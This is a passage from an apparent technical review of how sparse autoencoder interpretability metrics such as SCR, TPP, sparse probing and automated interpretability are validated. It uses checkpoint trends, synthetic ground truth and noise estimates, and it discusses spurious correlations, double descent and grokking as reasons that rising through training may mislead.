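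These declines are slow. The steepest TPP slope in the table amounts to a loss of about 0.09 over the last 1.4 billion tokens, and public SAEs for the same model score around 0.35 to 0.40 at N = 500. Still, most of the declines are probably not noise. Chanin gives no error margins for the slopes, but also ran each evaluation repeatedly on one fixed SAE, which gives a rough estimate of the noise in a single score. If the errors at the 24 checkpoints behind each slope were independent and of that size, the standard error would be about 0.004 for SCR at N = 10, where both declines are many times larger. For TPP at N = 10 it would be about 0.005, so the smallest of the four rises, +0.010, could more easily be noise.

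Each of the four SAEs came from a single training run, and another run might have given different slopes. But in 12 shorter runs of Matryoshka SAEs, with three seeds for each of four variants, Chanin again found that TPP rose at low N and fell at high N, and that SCR fell at high N.

### Why the results differ

The three tests had less in common than their shared metrics suggest.

| | Karvonen and colleagues, 2024 | Karvonen and colleagues, SAEBench paper | Chanin |
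|---|---|---|---|
| Layer of Gemma-2-2B | 19 | 12 | 12 |
| SAE types | TopK, standard | TopK, standard | BatchTopK, Matryoshka |
| Length of run (tokens) | 200 million | 500 million | 1.5 billion |
| Checkpoints | 5 | 6 | 28 |
| Untrained SAE | Included | Included | Saved, but left out of the analysis |
| N | Up to 50 | 5 to 500, mainly 20 | 2 to 500 |
| Language model filters the latents | Yes | No | No |

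N is the difference with the best evidence behind it. Chanin varied it while keeping the SAEs, layer and data the same, and the sign of TPP's slope changed between N = 10 and N = 50. But N cannot be the whole explanation, because TPP rose in 2024 with up to 50 latents switched off.

The type of SAE also matters, at least for SCR. At N = 10, SCR fell on both BatchTopK SAEs but not on the Matryoshka SAEs, which had the same layer and training data. This comparison includes only two SAEs of each type, and it does not show how SCR would have changed on the TopK and standard SAEs used in the earlier tests.

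In the 2024 test, a language model inspected the selected latents and discarded those it judged irrelevant to the task. Karvonen and colleagues also computed the scores without this filter. Across SAEs, the filtered and unfiltered scores correlated strongly, at 0.88 for TPP and 0.81 for SCR. But the filter did matter for untrained SAEs. Without it, a standard SAE with random weights did relatively well on TPP. The team suspected this was because about 9,000 of its latents were active at once, far more than the 2,304 entries of the activation vector. Consistent with this, Chanin later found that an SAE with random weights, adjusted to have as few active latents as a trained one, had a TPP close to zero at N = 10. That experiment differed in other ways too, including N, so it does not confirm the explanation.

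The simplest explanation may be that the studies looked at different periods of training, but nobody has tested this. The 2024 checkpoints fell at 0, 2, 20, 62 and 200 million tokens. Chanin's slopes start at 100 million, so only the last of those checkpoints lies in the period they cover. If a score climbed from 0 to 0.30 in the first 20 million tokens, reached 0.34 at 100 million, and then drifted down to 0.28 by 1.5 billion, a test comparing the start with the end would show a rise, but a line fitted from 100 million onwards would slope down. Averages could also have hidden falls on individual SAEs in the earlier tests.

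The audit's slopes leave out the untrained SAE and the first 100 million tokens, so they cannot establish Chanin's claim that the falls at N = 500 imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. They show only that more training lowers the scores after the early gains. The implication is false for SCR at N = 10, where a trained SAE scored 0.208 in a separate experiment and the version with random weights scored −0.002.

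Another possibility is that the SAEs did get worse at what SCR measures. In the launch post, Karvonen and colleagues note that feature absorption increases with training time. If other latents gradually take over part of the role of the "gender" latent, switching off the ten most important ones will leave more of the gender signal behind, and SCR will correctly fall. In the SAEBench paper, they suggest a similar explanation for why SCR is lower for larger SAEs of most types. This explanation is only a conjecture for the falls during training, because Chanin did not measure absorption. But an SAE can get better at reconstructing activations while getting worse at isolating concepts, so the falls alone do not prove that the metric is at fault.

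A more recent experiment shows that the same scores can support different conclusions, depending on what researchers assume. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained separate SAEs on activations from 5, 25, 50 and 500 million tokens instead of saving checkpoints from one run. SCR moved up and down with no consistent direction, and TPP hardly changed, although the latents changed a great deal. On one Gemma SAE, the share of latents that closely matched a latent of the 500-million-token SAE rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the separation TPP measures needs relatively little data, but someone running a checkpoint-order test would conclude from the same flat scores that TPP is insensitive to quality.

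### Checking the metrics against known features

To get past this impasse, Chanin used artificial activations with known features. They come from a generator that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built to resemble a language model. It has 16,384 features, each a fixed direction dᵢ in a space of 768 dimensions, and it makes an activation by adding up the features that are active at the time:

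a = Σ cᵢ dᵢ + b

The coefficient cᵢ is the strength of feature i, and is zero when the feature is inactive. About 34 features are active on average, and some are active much more often than others. Many features belong to hierarchies, so a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is.

An SAE trains on these activations without access to the directions dᵢ. Afterwards, researchers can compare what it learned with the truth in two ways. For dictionary recovery, a program pairs the SAE's latents with the true features, one to one, so as to make the pairs as similar as possible. With wⱼ as the direction of latent j and m as the number of pairs, the score is the average similarity:

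dictionary recovery = (1/m) Σ |wⱼ · dᵢ|

The other measure, F1, scores how well each latent detects when its closest feature is active. It combines two proportions: how often the feature is active when the latent is, and how often the latent is active when the feature is.

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity. Each had 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because real SAEs probably also have fewer latents than the model has concepts. The audit adds an "oracle", an artificial SAE that contains the 4,096 most common features and gives their exact activity. The oracle scores a perfect 1 on both measures.

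The evaluation tasks imitate the originals. TPP uses four sibling features from a hierarchy in place of the professions, and SCR uses two features from different hierarchies in place of profession and gender. The table shows the rank correlations across the 35 trained SAEs alongside the trends from the Gemma runs.

| Metric | N | Trend through training | Correlation with dictionary recovery | Correlation with F1 |
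|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 10 | Rises on all four SAEs | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 100 | Falls on all four | +0.46 | −0.57 |
| TPP | 500 | Falls on all four | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | Falls on two of four | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR | 100 | Falls on all four | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR | 500 | Falls on all four | −0.64 | −0.42 |

The two kinds of evidence agree that SCR is a bad metric at high N, but they conflict for TPP. A researcher who used checkpoint order to choose N for TPP would pick 10, where the score rises on every SAE, and reject 500, where it falls on every SAE. Yet TPP's correlation with dictionary recovery is about zero at N = 10 and +0.60 at N = 500. Its correlation with F1 is negative at every N, but less so at N = 500 than at N = 10.

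The conflict between the trends and the correlations is only suggestive, because they come from different SAEs. The trends follow four SAEs during training on a real language model, while the correlations compare 35 finished SAEs of different designs on synthetic data. A metric could track one SAE's improvement during training and still rank finished SAEs badly, or the reverse.

The number of active latents may also explain the disagreement between dictionary recovery and F1. Synthetic SAEs with more active latents tend to have equal or higher dictionary recovery, but for most designs they have lower F1. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues found that TPP favours SAEs with many active latents. A metric that simply rose with the number of active latents would correlate positively with dictionary recovery and negatively with F1, as TPP does at N = 100 and N = 500. The +0.60 may therefore partly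 reflect sparsity rather than quality.

A control experiment gives another reason for doubt. Chanin also computed TPP on features the SAEs should mostly not have learned, those outside the 4,096 most common. Scores on these features should reveal little about an SAE's quality, yet they correlated with dictionary recovery more strongly than scores on the common features did (+0.42 for N = 10 and +0.71 for N = 500).

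SCR at N = 10 looks like the best setting in the table, but it ranks the perfect oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. The correlation of +0.65 shows that SCR can roughly sort ordinary SAEs, while the oracle's rank shows that the ordering becomes unreliable for nearly perfect ones. A developer who kept improving an SAE could eventually see its SCR fall. The correlation also ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin changed how often or how strongly the synthetic features were active. Each of those variants had only five trained SAEs and one set of tasks, so chance could account for some of the spread.

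How well these results apply to language models depends on how realistic the generator is. It is built on the same assumption as SAEs, that concepts are directions that add together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present the test as a minimum requirement, arguing that a design that fails under ideal conditions is unlikely to work on a real model. They also found that Matryoshka SAEs recover the synthetic features best but reconstruct activations poorly, which matches the SAEBench results for that design. However, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, with other training settings, Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features worst of four designs. The ranking of designs therefore depends on how researchers train them, even when the true features are known.

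### Noise and small differences

A metric can follow quality on average and still be too noisy to use. To measure the noise, Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same public SAE, changing only the seed. At N = 10, SCR averaged 0.174 with a standard deviation of 0.008, while TPP averaged only 0.025 with a standard deviation of 0.010.

From the standard deviation s, the audit works out how far apart two SAEs must score before a researcher who has evaluated each of them once can call the difference real at the 95% level. The threshold is

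t × s × √2 ≈ 3.93 s

where t is 2.78, the usual multiplier when s comes from five measurements. For SCR at N = 10, the threshold is 0.031. For TPP at N = 10, it is about 0.039, which is larger than the average score itself. So the setting at which TPP passes the checkpoint-order test is also one where a single evaluation can tell very little. A trend line averages over many checkpoints and can detect a change that no single comparison would.

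Researchers usually want to compare similar SAEs, and here most of SAEBench struggles. For the 12 shorter runs, Chanin split the variation in each metric into three parts: differences between the four variants, differences between training seeds within a variant, and differences between the checkpoints of one run. The useful quantity is the first part as a share of the total:

share = V_variant / (V_variant + V_seed + V_checkpoint)

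In simulations with pure noise, the share exceeded 0.20 less than once in a thousand trials. Only seven of the 34 scores exceeded 0.20. Four were basic measures such as reconstruction error, two came from a probing test called sae-probes, and one came from RAVEL, a test of editing facts. SCR and TPP at N = 10 had shares of about 0.09 and 0.10. The variant with the best SCR at N = 10 was also different for each of the three training seeds, though that would happen 38% of the time if the winners were random.

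The shares understate how well some metrics work. A steady rise during training counts as variation between checkpoints, so it lowers the share, even though metrics that change a lot through training tend to do well on the checkpoint-order test. For example, TPP at N = 500 declined during training and has a share of only 0.05, yet the same variant scored best on it with all three seeds. The four variants may also be almost equally good, in which case a metric's failure to separate them is not a flaw.

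When the SAEs were very different, the metrics ranked them in moderately similar orders, with an average correlation of +0.44. For the four similar variants, the average correlation was +0.08, so a team that wants to present a small change as an improvement can probably find a metric that supports the claim.

### The metrics that did well

Chanin rates sae-probes as the most reliable metric in the audit. It is a version of sparse probing, which tests whether a probe can detect a concept, such as the language of a text, from only k latents. It uses 113 datasets, compared with five in the original SAEBench version. Both versions rose steadily through training, as did the main RAVEL score and automated interpretability. RAVEL tests whether researchers can change one fact in the model without disturbing others, such as moving Paris to Japan while keeping French as its language. In automated interpretability,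 one language model describes a latent and another uses the description to predict when the latent will be active.

Sparse probing also did well on the synthetic data. When the concept to detect combined a feature the SAE should have learned with one it should not have, accuracy at k = 16 correlated at +0.82 with dictionary recovery and +0.46 with F1. On easier tasks, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 although dictionary recovery ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so the metric could not separate good SAEs from mediocre ones. Chanin could not check RAVEL or automated interpretability this way because both need real language. The evidence for them comes from their trends and low noise.

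A metric could rise during training even if it didn't depend on the whole SAE. Chanin shuffled a trained SAE's decoder, so that every latent was active at the same times as before but pointed in the wrong direction. This made the SAE useless for reconstructing or editing activations. The table shows the effect on the scores.

| Metric | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 |
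| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.208 | −0.002 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.046 | 0.004 |

Three of the four metrics with good trends did not detect the damage, because they depend only on when latents are active. SCR, which fell during training on two SAEs, detected it clearly. Training improves an SAE's encoder and decoder together, so a metric that measures only one of them can still rise at every checkpoint.

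Another weakness of automated interpretability is that its scores depend more on how researchers run the evaluation than on the design of the SAE, according to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026). In one version of the metric, tested on SAEs for a small Pythia model, the random choice of example texts accounted for 59% of the variation in scores, and the design of the SAE for less than 7%. Scores from papers that use different procedures are therefore hard to compare. These findings need not contradict the low noise in the audit, because Chanin averaged over 1,000 latents and used a single procedure throughout. Van der Ben and colleagues also found that averages were mostly stable, while the scores of individual latents were not.

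Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. The evidence supports this well for TPP and for SCR at high N. It is more mixed for SCR at N = 10, which sorts ordinary synthetic SAEs fairly well and detects a broken decoder that the recommended probing metrics miss. Some researchers still use both metrics, as in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (November 2026).

The advice also bears on which SAEs researchers prefer. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight metrics, including SCR and TPP. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, accepts the audit's objections to SCR and TPP but points out that Matryoshka SAEs still lead on feature absorption, which the audit did not cover, and on RAVEL, which passed the audit.

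## What does a metric prove by rising through training?

If a model improves from its first checkpoint to its last and a metric's score rises too, the score may have risen because of the improvement or because of something else that training changed. With only one run, it may also have risen by chance.

### Other things that grow during training

Weight norm is a simple example. It measures the overall size of a model's weights (the square root of the sum of their squares), and nobody would use it to judge how well a model reasons. Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, tracked it through 104 checkpoints of T5-base, a language model with 220 million parameters. It grew almost exactly in proportion to the square root of the number of training steps (r² = 1.00), so its ρ would be close to 1, higher than that of most benchmarks.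 They also trained small models of two designs, and weight norm grew in both, even though one predicted text much better than the other.

Weights do not always grow, however. *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (2026) tracks the typical size of one group of attention weights through the Pythia runs. In the model with 70 million parameters, it peaked near step 10,000 and then fell by 46%, while in the model with 6.9 billion it was still rising at the last checkpoint. Weight size, though useless as a metric, would therefore pass a test for rising through training on the larger model and fail it on the smaller one.

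A more realistic danger is that a metric depends on length, fluency or memorisation. If a language model grades the answers and gives higher scores to long ones, scores will rise as the tested model learns to write longer answers. Growing fluency may have raised the Norwegian answer-probability scores in the same way.

Suppose that 200 of a benchmark's 1,000 four-option questions also appear in the training text, spread evenly through it. The model memorises the answer to each one when it reads it and guesses on the rest. Its expected accuracy is 25% at the start, 32.5% halfway through and 40% at the end. This rise comes entirely from memorised answers, though it could be mistaken for steady progress in reasoning.

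A metric can even pass while penalising quality. Suppose that

score = 2 × length − quality

and that length and quality both go up by one unit between checkpoints. The score then also goes up by one unit each time, and ρ is 1. But if two finished models write answers of the same length, the better model gets the lower score. Researchers mostly want metrics for comparing finished models, and there the confounder may no longer move together with quality as it did during training.

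### Why one run counts for so little

A run with 28 checkpoints provides fewer than 28 independent pieces of evidence, because each checkpoint starts from the weights of the one before. If a score happens to be high at step 50,000, it will probably still be high at step 51,000.

Yule (1926) showed in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* that unrelated series can correlate strongly. His experiments included random walks, series in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, simulated 100 pairs of independent random walks, each with 50 values. A standard test at the 5% level should have been significant for about five pairs, but it was significant for about 75.

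The closest match to a checkpoint-order test is in Nelson and Kang's *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*. They found that time appeared to explain about 44% of the variation in random walks with no underlying trend, however long the series was. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.66, positive or negative.

This makes the usual threshold of ρ ≥ 0.5 easier to reach by chance than it looks. For an unrelated metric with 11 checkpoints, the chance in one run is about 6% if its scores are independent, but a rough calculation gives about 30% if they follow a random walk. For an average over five runs, the chance rises from almost zero to 4 or 5%. Real scores probably lie between these extremes, because some of their variation is independent measurement noise at each checkpoint.

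Saving more checkpoints from the same run hardly helps. Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, proved that Spearman's ρ between two such walks does not converge to zero as they get longer. In their simulations, ρ² averaged 0.219 with 100 points and 0.224 with 2,000. With 2,000 points, ρ was above 0.5 or below −0.5 in 36.8% of pairs, and the usual significance test wrongly found a relationship in about 95%. The test was wrong almost as often with Kendall's τ. These results apply most directly when researchers compare a new metric with an older one along a single run, because both scores may behave like random walks.

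Economists have remedies, but they do not transfer well. Granger and Newbold recommended also analysing the changes between neighbouring values, which cut the false findings in their simulation from 76% to 8%. In a checkpoint-order test, the changes add up to the last score minus the first:

(s₂ − s₁) + (s₃ − s₂) + … + (sₙ − sₙ₋₁) = sₙ − s₁

The average change therefore depends only on the first and last checkpoints. The checkpoints between them help to estimate the noise, but not the trend. Another remedy is to include time as an extra variable. *On spurious regressions with trending variables* (2016) finds that this works when simple linear trends cause the false relationship, but not when the series are also highly autocorrelated, as successive checkpoints are. It would not help here anyway, because the checkpoint-order test relies only on a relationship with time.

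Counting runs is safer than counting checkpoints. If a metric is unrelated to training and equally likely to trend up or down by chance, the probability that it rises in all of five independent runs is (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%, whether each run has ten checkpoints or a thousand. Researchers who ignore the sign of ρ would also count five falls as a success, which doubles the probability to 1/16.

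Trying many metrics weakens the evidence further. Among 20 unrelated metrics whose trends are independent of one another, the probability that at least one rises in all five runs is 1 − (31/32)²⁰, or 47%.

The five runs also have to differ in their training text or its order. Otherwise, a batch of unusual text near the end could raise the score in every run. The extra Pythia runs avoid this because their seeds also change the batches.

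But more runs protect only against chance. If somebody trained T5-base five more times, its weight norm would very probably grow every time.

### When the contrast is too easy

Scores often rise steeply at the start of training and slowly afterwards. A metric can then pass a checkpoint-order test merely by separating an untrained model from a trained one, which doesn't require a new metric.

SCR and TPP gained most of their final value early in SAE training, and reconstruction can improve even faster. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues describe an SAE that explained 80% of the variance in a model's activations after 5% of training, 82% after 10%, and 86% at the end. After the first 5% of training, most of its latents still pointed close to their random starting directions.

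The choice of checkpoints determines how much this matters for ρ. Suppose that a metric puts the earliest checkpoints in the right order, below all the others, but orders the last m of n checkpoints at random. Its expected ρ is

1 − m(m² − 1) / (n(n² − 1))

| Checkpoints (n) | Early ones in the right order | Late ones in random order (m) | Expected ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 0.89 |
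| 28 | 1 | 27 | 0.10 |
| 28 | 3 | 25 | 0.29 |

With five checkpoints, a metric that only separates the untrained model from the rest has an average ρ of exactly 0.5, the usual threshold. With six, a metric that does not distinguish between the last three averages 0.89. Karvonen and colleagues tested SCR and TPP with equally few checkpoints. They reported average scores rather than ρ, but an early jump can dominate those just as easily. Using many evenly spaced checkpoints makes the test harder to pass with an early jump alone.

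Even then, neighbouring checkpoints late in a run may differ much less than the models a researcher wants to compare, or in different ways. In Chanin's audit, the SAE metrics broadly agreed when the SAEs were very different, but hardly at all when they were similar.

### Good scores from random transformers

Some metrics give high scores even when the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they compared five versions of the language model:

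- the trained model
- the checkpoint from before training
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers, drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept (the embeddings turn each token into a vector at the input, and a matching matrix turns vectors back into tokens at the output)
- a control, which was the trained model with fresh random noise in place of the input vector every time a token occurred.

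They then ran automated interpretability on 100 latents from each SAE with a 70-billion-parameter language model. They gave the model examples with certain tokens marked, and it predicted from its explanation of a latent whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated that latent. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a correctly marked example gets a higher rating than an incorrectly marked one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

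For the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Heap and colleagues published sixteen randomly chosen latents from the trained version as examples, and these average 0.85. The gap between trained and random was wider for the smallest models, and earlier research found that the scores separated trained single-layer transformers from random ones. Trained and random models therefore often score similarly, but not always.

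This is likely because a random transformer still preserves which token it was given. In the SAE for the untrained checkpoint, for example, one latent responded to the word "trainers" and another to "papers". Such latents are easy to explain, although the transformer has computed nothing interesting. The control destroys the link between a token and its vector, so the control's latents have no simple explanation.

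To look for a difference that was not visible in the scores, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models, as expected if those layers represent more abstract concepts, but stayed low in the random models. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many different tokens and were still easy to explain, which was not visible in the average score.

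These results are compatible with Chanin's finding that automated interpretability rises as an SAE trains. Chanin trained the SAE while the language model stayed fixed, whereas Heap and colleagues changed the language model and trained an SAE on each version. They also found that SAEs trained on only a million tokens scored worse than those trained on a billion, especially in later layers, so the metric does respond to SAE training. But a high score means that the SAE's latents are easy to describe, and an SAE can often find such latents in a random transformer too.

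Heap and colleagues tested only Pythia models, using one source of text and one model to write explanations. They object to treating a high average score as proof that an SAE has found features the transformer learned, but they do not claim that SAEs learn nothing more from trained transformers than from random ones.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model unchanged and restricted the SAE. They trained SAEs on 500 million tokens but kept part of each one at or near its random starting values. In one version, the decoder kept its random directions throughout training. In another, the decoder could change, but each latent's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) In the last version, the encoder kept its random weights,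 which largely determined the texts that activated each latent.

The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds. In the probing columns, guessing would give 0.5.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
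| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Automated interpretability scores were also similar, at 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one whose decoder stayed near its random initialization. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs.

That claim is too strong. Across the layers and models tested, the fully trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. Even with only three seeds, it was significantly better in 21 of 30 for probing with one latent and in 20 of 30 for RAVEL. The metrics usually detect the difference, but much of the score does not depend on the learning. In probing with one latent, the SAE with a random encoder still had about 60% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing.

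The version whose decoder stays near its random start is also less random than it sounds. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a similarity of only about 0.02 with any given feature. A latent that moves as far as the limit allows can raise that to about 0.6, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, so it could have learned a good deal about the feature. The versions with fully random parts are the cleaner test, though randomizing the decoder is not much of a test for probing, which depends only on when latents are active.

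In synthetic experiments, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. A BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance, but only three of the features had a latent with a similarity above 0.8. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features in the same setting, so the task was possible. Variance explained will almost always rise during training because SAEs train to reconstruct activations, so the rise would have been misleading evidence that the BatchTopK SAE was recovering features.

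### A test that can only reject

Defenders of the checkpoint-order test can accept all of this, because they treat rising through training as a necessary condition for a good metric and use the test to catch bad ones. Chanin lists a rise through training as one of five requirements. A metric should also follow ground truth where it exists, give repeatable scores, separate SAEs by more than its own noise, and rank them the same way when researchers change settings that should not matter. The audit also warns that an arbitrary function of the latents could be repeatable and separate SAEs well while measuring the wrong thing.

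The logic is sound as long as the model improved and the metric is not too hard for the improvement to show. The test's value then depends on how many bad metrics fail it. Suppose half of all proposed metrics are good, and good ones pass 95% of the time.

| Share of bad metrics that pass | Probability that a metric is good if it passes | Probability that it is bad if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 95% |
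| 50% | 66% | 91% |
| 90% | 51% | 67% |

The middle row fits the defence well. If bad metrics drift up or down at random, about half of them pass a single run. A failure is then strong evidence against a metric, while a pass raises the probability that it is good only from 50% to 66%. The bottom row is closer to the truth if most bad metrics measure something that grows with training, such as length or fluency. Adding runs moves metrics that drift at random towards the top row, but not metrics that measure something that grows with training.

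The defence justifies dropping a metric that falls during training. It gives much less support for treating a rise as evidence that a new metric is valid, especially if the metric was designed to measure something that training directly optimises.

Even rejecting a metric for failing to rise assumes that the model improved. If the model got worse in a fifth of runs, and good metrics correctly fell in nearly all of those runs, the 91% in the middle row would drop to 68%.

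## When does more training on the same task make a model worse?

A model can get worse at the task it is training on. The familiar cause is overfitting, in which the model fits repeated examples more and more closely while its predictions on new examples get worse. Researchers have also found three stranger patterns. In double descent, error on new examples falls, rises and then falls again. In grokking, test accuracy stays low for a long time and then jumps. In late collapse, a network that has learned to handle new examples loses much of that ability. Each pattern can make a checkpoint-order test give the wrong result, but most of the evidence comes from small networks that pass over the same data thousands of times.

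### Double descent

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) showed in *Deep Double Descent* that a model can recover if training continues after it starts to overfit, whereas statisticians used to expect it only to get worse. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, for up to 4,000 epochs (passes through the training data). In many experiments they added label noise by deliberately mislabeling some images. With 20% of the labels wrong, the test error of a large network fell, rose as the network came close to fitting every training label, and fell again. A medium-sized network got worse and did not recover. A small one never came close to fitting the labels, and it improved throughout.

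Their explanation uses a quantity called effective model complexity, the largest number of training examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error:

EMC = max { n : expected training error on n examples ≤ ε }

Deep Double Descent defines the effective model complexity (EMC) of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit with an average training error of at most ε, which the paper sets to 0.1. Longer training raises the EMC, and test error may rise while the EMC is close to the actual number of training examples. The paper's suggested explanation is that only about one version of the network fits the data at this point, so forcing it to fit wrong labels distorts everything else it has learned. With further training, many versions fit the data, and training tends to find one that fits the wrong labels with little effect on other images. The paper gives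 no general rule for how wide the range is in which test error may rise.

Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, trained a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels for 100,000 epochs. For the first 100 epochs, the network learned only the correctly labelled images, and test loss fell. From epoch 100 to about epoch 7,000, it learned the wrong labels too, and test loss rose. After that, test loss fell again. A five-layer network showed no such rise, while a three-layer network's test loss rose and did not fall again.

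An accurate metric should decline between epochs 100 and 7,000. How much this lowers its ρ depends on which checkpoints the researcher saves, because the interval covers 7% of the epochs but 37% of the run on a logarithmic scale. Suppose ten checkpoints, spaced roughly logarithmically, have true quality ranks of 1, 3, 6, 9, 7, 4, 2, 5, 8 and 10. A perfect metric would then have a ρ of 0.53, just above the usual threshold. If the run had stopped at the seventh checkpoint, its ρ would be 0.21. Accuracy on the training labels, including the wrong ones, is a bad metric, but its ρ is close to 1 wherever the run stops because it keeps rising as the network memorises the labels.

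Some metrics follow test error through the interval when more training makes a model worse. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) measured how strongly a network's output reacts to small changes in the image. In sufficiently large networks trained with 20% wrong labels, this sensitivity went through double descent alongside test error. *Training Scale-Invariant Neural Networks on the Sphere Can Happen in Three Regimes* (2022) found that sharpness, or how steeply the loss rises when the weights change, also went through double descent and peaked at about the same time as test error. A checkpoint-order test would score both metrics lower for tracking the rise in test error, even though this tracking makes them informative.

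Whether more training makes a model worse depends heavily on label noise. Nakkiran and colleagues found double descent over training time in all eleven settings they checked with 10 to 20% wrong labels, and in none of the eight without added noise, but they regard the noise as a stand-in for any data that a model finds hard to represent. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) varied the noise more finely, with ten seeds for each combination of noise and network width. With no added noise, test error fell throughout training. At 2.5%, a peak in test error began to appear, but it was no larger than the random variation. At 10%, wide networks had a strong peak, and their best checkpoint came before it. At levels in between, there was still a peak but the last checkpoint was the best, so a comparison of early and late checkpoints would have given the right answer.

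Models trained on clean labels can also get worse with more training. On two translation tasks without added noise, Nakkiran and colleagues found no double descent over training time, but stopping at the best point gave a much lower test error than training to the end. This is ordinary overfitting, and it makes checkpoint order just as unreliable for validating a metric.

Later work argues that training settings can both cause and remove double descent. *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020) disputes the explanation based on complexity. It argues that different parts of a network learn at different speeds, each with its own U-shaped error curve, and that two such curves with minima at different times add up to a curve with two dips. Small networks can show the effect as well as large ones. The paper also reports that rescaling the step sizes so that the parts learn at more similar times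 reduces the effect.

### Grokking and hidden progress

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small datasets generated by simple algorithms. In some cases, a network fitted its training examples but stayed at chance on all others for so long that more training seemed useless, then suddenly improved to perfect test accuracy. Networks needed more training to generalize when the dataset was smaller.

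To learn what happens during the wait, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, analyzed the internal workings of one such network, a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113. In this arithmetic, the count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%.

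The finished network treats numbers as angles. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The network computes

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and the matching sine, and then scores every possible answer c by

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This score is highest when c is the right answer. The network adds the scores for five frequencies, so the right answer gets the full amount from each, while the scores for a wrong answer partly cancel out. Nanda and colleagues found that removing any of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss a lot, and that removing everything else lowered it by 70%.

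From this they built two measures computable at every checkpoint. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five frequencies remain in its output. Excluded loss is its loss on the training data when those five are removed. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, ordinary training and test loss stayed flat, but restricted loss began to fall and excluded loss rose. The network was therefore starting to rely more on the general algorithm and less on memorised answers. Test accuracy jumped between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay, a setting that pulls all weights towards zero at each step, removed the memorised solution.

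Test accuracy would do poorly on a checkpoint-order test here, although nobody doubts that it measures performance on new sums. Suppose that a researcher saves a checkpoint every 1,000 epochs up to epoch 40,000, that accuracy is low at the first ten and high at the other thirty, and that noise decides the order within each group. The expected ρ is

1 − (10(10² − 1) + 30(30² − 1)) / (40(40² − 1)) = 0.56

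If the run had stopped at epoch 9,000, the expected ρ would have been 0. Restricted loss, with its sign reversed, would have done much better on this shorter run, but so would an epoch counter or the total size of the weights, which shrank smoothly during the same period.

There is fairly good evidence that restricted loss measures progress and not just training time. It can fall only if the five frequencies give better answers, and the removal experiments show that the finished network depends on them. The main objection is that Nanda and colleagues chose the frequencies with hindsight, taking them from the finished network and then looking for them in earlier checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes this as the typical way to construct progress measures. Any measure of resemblance to the final network will tend to move towards its final value, even in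 a run that ends badly. A better test would be a comparison with runs that never grok. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, and a measure that moved just as much in those runs would only reflect how long the network had trained.

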